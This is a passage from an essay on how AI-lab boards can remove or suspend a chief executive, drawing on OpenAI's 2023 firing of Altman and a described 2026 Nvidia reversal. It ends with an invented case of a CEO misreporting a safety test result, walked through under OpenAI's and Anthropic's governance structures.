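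The directors need lawyers who do not work for the chief executive. Toner says OpenAI's directors had a legal team. But after the firing, another lawyer told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned immediately, Fortune (2023) reported. A director with her own counsel could have checked that claim within the hour. Delaware's courts also look favourably on boards that consult independent advisers, according to LegalTech News. Such advice costs money and takes perhaps a day or two, and a lawyer may confirm that a dismissal is lawful without noticing that it will fail. LegalTech News also recommends consulting communications and investor relations specialists.

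A written record of reasons should contain more than accusations. Ilya Sutskever's 52-page memo contained many, but the directors had not looked at Altman's or Greg Brockman's personnel files or let either man give his side, according to Lopatto. A useful record would state what the directors had checked, which milder steps they had considered, and why they had not asked the accused executive for an explanation. Having to justify not asking might persuade them to ask. However, an opponent may later obtain the record in court, so directors may write it mainly to protect themselves.

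The board also needs an interim chief executive who will defend its decision, or at least not work against it. It could routinely choose an emergency successor every year, so that it does not have to sound out a candidate the night before it removes the chief executive. But a named successor gains if the chief executive is removed, which makes her a less convincing witness against him. If Mira Murati had been the named successor in 2023, Altman could have dismissed her evidence as motivated by ambition.

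Directors who give only a short explanation leave others to supply the rest. The day after Altman's firing, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" and that communication between Altman and the board had broken down, according to The Straits Times' *Sam Altman won the war for ChatGPT maker OpenAI*. Lightcap was not a director, and his memo made the directors' complaint sound less serious than they thought it was. A fuller statement from the directors might have exposed witnesses, or led to a defamation suit if it contained mistakes. They could have reduced these risks by separating what they had confirmed from what they were still investigating.

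GUBERNA's *The OpenAI saga*, from Belgium's institute of directors, suggests an external audit when a board cannot settle its own conflicts. WilmerHale's review of the firing was close to such an audit. But according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner and Tasha McCauley complained that OpenAI had not given the report to employees, the press or the public. A board could commit, on the day it acts, to publishing the findings by a set date, before anyone knows whom they will embarrass. Some witnesses would then speak less freely, and the company might wait months for the findings.

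### Decisions that expire

Another safeguard, modeled on emergency powers, would let a board act alone but only for a limited time. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress approves their involvement, the president must end it within 60 days, or 90 if the forces need the time to withdraw safely. Similarly, federal regulators can suspend a bank executive immediately in serious cases, but the executive then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

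A lab could adapt both ideas. For example, its board could suspend a chief executive on full pay, with the suspension ending after 30 days unless a second body confirmed it. The executive would get a hearing, and the directors would have to present evidence they had verified. They could also reverse a suspension more easily than a dismissal.

But the deadline would give his supporters a date to campaign towards, and in 2023 they needed only five days to get him reinstated. Boards might also find ways around it, much as the Obama administration did in 2011 when it continued air operations over Libya past the 60-day limit by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". A halt on a dangerous model should last until somebody with the authority to lift it votes to do so. If it expired automatically, a board that failed to agree in time would release the model by default.

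### How these safeguards worked at Nvidia

Nvidia, which makes the chips that most labs use to train their models, tried several of these safeguards in November 2026. It is an ordinary listed company without a mission guardian.

Outlook India's *What Happened Behind Nvidia's Closed Doors Before Jensen Huang Resigned?* reports that the board announced an independent investigation on Sunday 8 November and backed Huang. On Tuesday the independent directors hired outside lawyers, and on Wednesday the board met, reportedly to consider removing him. On Thursday Nvidia announced that he had resigned, that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company in the meantime, and that it had appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones. It did not explain his departure in detail.

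On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Five days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him, 11 days after accepting his resignation. Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026) reports that an open letter supporting him had more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from people the organisers identified as employees. Nvidia's shares rose about a third in early trading after the announcement.

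So the decision did not last, even though the board had outside lawyers and a willing interim chief executive. Surprise does not fully explain the reversal, because the public had known about the investigation for days before Huang left. In *Why Nvidia had no choice but to take back Jensen Huang*, Armstrong blames the lack of a succession plan and of an independent board. He thinks the company had to take Huang back because Huang himself had failed to build either.

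The reversal may have been right. The board said that it had met Huang and was satisfied with his candour, and that government officials had given it information that removed its concerns about national security. But President Trump said his own intervention had mattered, and nobody has published what the officials told the directors. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) quotes the political scientist Daniel Kinderman calling the episode "crony capitalism". The directors also reversed their decision before their investigation had finished. If they had announced at the start when its findings were due, they would have had a legitimate reason to tell everyone, including the president, to wait.

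Some of Nvidia's directors may still lose their seats over the episode. The directors have discussed adding members to the board or replacing some current ones, according to a Semafor report described in IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026).

### A false safety report, four days before release

This case is invented. On Monday morning, an engineer shows an outside director the log of a test that measured whether a new model helps amateurs attack power stations. The model failed the test, but the chief executive had told the board a week earlier that it passed. The company plans to release the model on Friday.

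*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee the company ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board.

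Unlike Toner, the invented directors find out before the release. They should first have a lawyer copy the test records and protect the engineer. Then they have to decide what to do about the model and about the chief executive, but only the decision about the model has to be made by Friday. Halting the release would give them time to ask the chief executive what happened. He may have lied, or he may have read the results of an earlier version.

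| Day | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI now | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Two directors call a special meeting for Wednesday | The Safety and Security Committee halts the release | Directors call a special meeting for Wednesday and alert the Trust |
| Tuesday | A director checks the log with Microsoft | Outside lawyers question the engineer and the chief executive | Outside lawyers and METR's staff check the log |
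| Wednesday | The board halts the release and hears the chief executive | The PBC's board hears the chief executive | The board halts the release and hears the chief executive |
| Thursday | Four of the six directors can suspend him | Six of the eight outside directors must agree to dismiss him | A majority of the directors present can suspend him |
| Friday | The directors explain themselves to staff and investors | The Foundation's board reviews the decision | The Trust reviews the decision |

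The table assumes that OpenAI's 2016 bylaws still applied in 2023 and that Anthropic's bylaws also require two days' notice.

At OpenAI in 2023, management would have kept control of the release until Wednesday unless all six directors, including the chief executive, signed a consent. The four could have acted sooner by using their powers as members, but only after removing two colleagues. If the test had gone through the joint safety committee, a director could have asked Microsoft's representatives what the committee had approved without revealing the dispute or what the board was considering. Microsoft would have heard about any suspension after Thursday's vote.

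Unlike in the real case, the directors would then have had a single serious incident that they had checked and could describe in public. This might not have been enough, because employees could still have demanded the chief executive's return and no second body existed to confirm the suspension.

OpenAI's present structure makes the halt much easier. The Committee can stop the release on Monday without waiting for the PBC's board, and it is not allowed to consider the lost revenue. Removing the chief executive is harder than in 2023, because three outside directors can block it. Some of them might, if the model passed a second test on Thursday. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified about a related situation in May, based on facts that Musk's side had yet to prove. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said that a board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without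 a safety review and falsely says it doesn't need one, even if the model proves safe.

The Foundation's board would be a poor second body, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be reviewing their own vote. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could write a separate opinion. The directors would also have to decide what to tell California's attorney general. They do not have to notify him of a halt or a dismissal, and since he is suing the company, their lawyers would warn them that anything they told him might become evidence. But if the sale documents for OpenAI's current private fundraising described the model as ready for release, the company would have to correct them before taking investors' money.

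Anthropic's board has six directors, including the chief executive, if the seat that was empty in October is still vacant. Under Delaware's default majority rule, the other five would need four votes to suspend him if he stayed in the meeting and abstained, but only three if he left the room. A director other than the chair should lead the inquiry, because the chair is his sister.

The Trust could fill the vacant seat before Wednesday, but if its appointee cast the deciding vote, the board's decision would look like the Trust's. It would do better to stay out of the vote and review the decision as the second body. It cannot formally overrule the directors, though it can replace the ones it elected. Unlike the Foundation, it has no reported overlap with the board it would review.

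Because Anthropic is listed, its largest investors could not expect a private call before the announcement unless they agreed to keep the news confidential. The NVCA agreement would not help them, since its information rights end when a company goes public. If Anthropic had already announced Friday's release, it should announce the delay promptly after Wednesday's vote, since the news could move its share price. If the board stripped the chief executive of his duties on Thursday, a Form 8-K would be due the following Wednesday.
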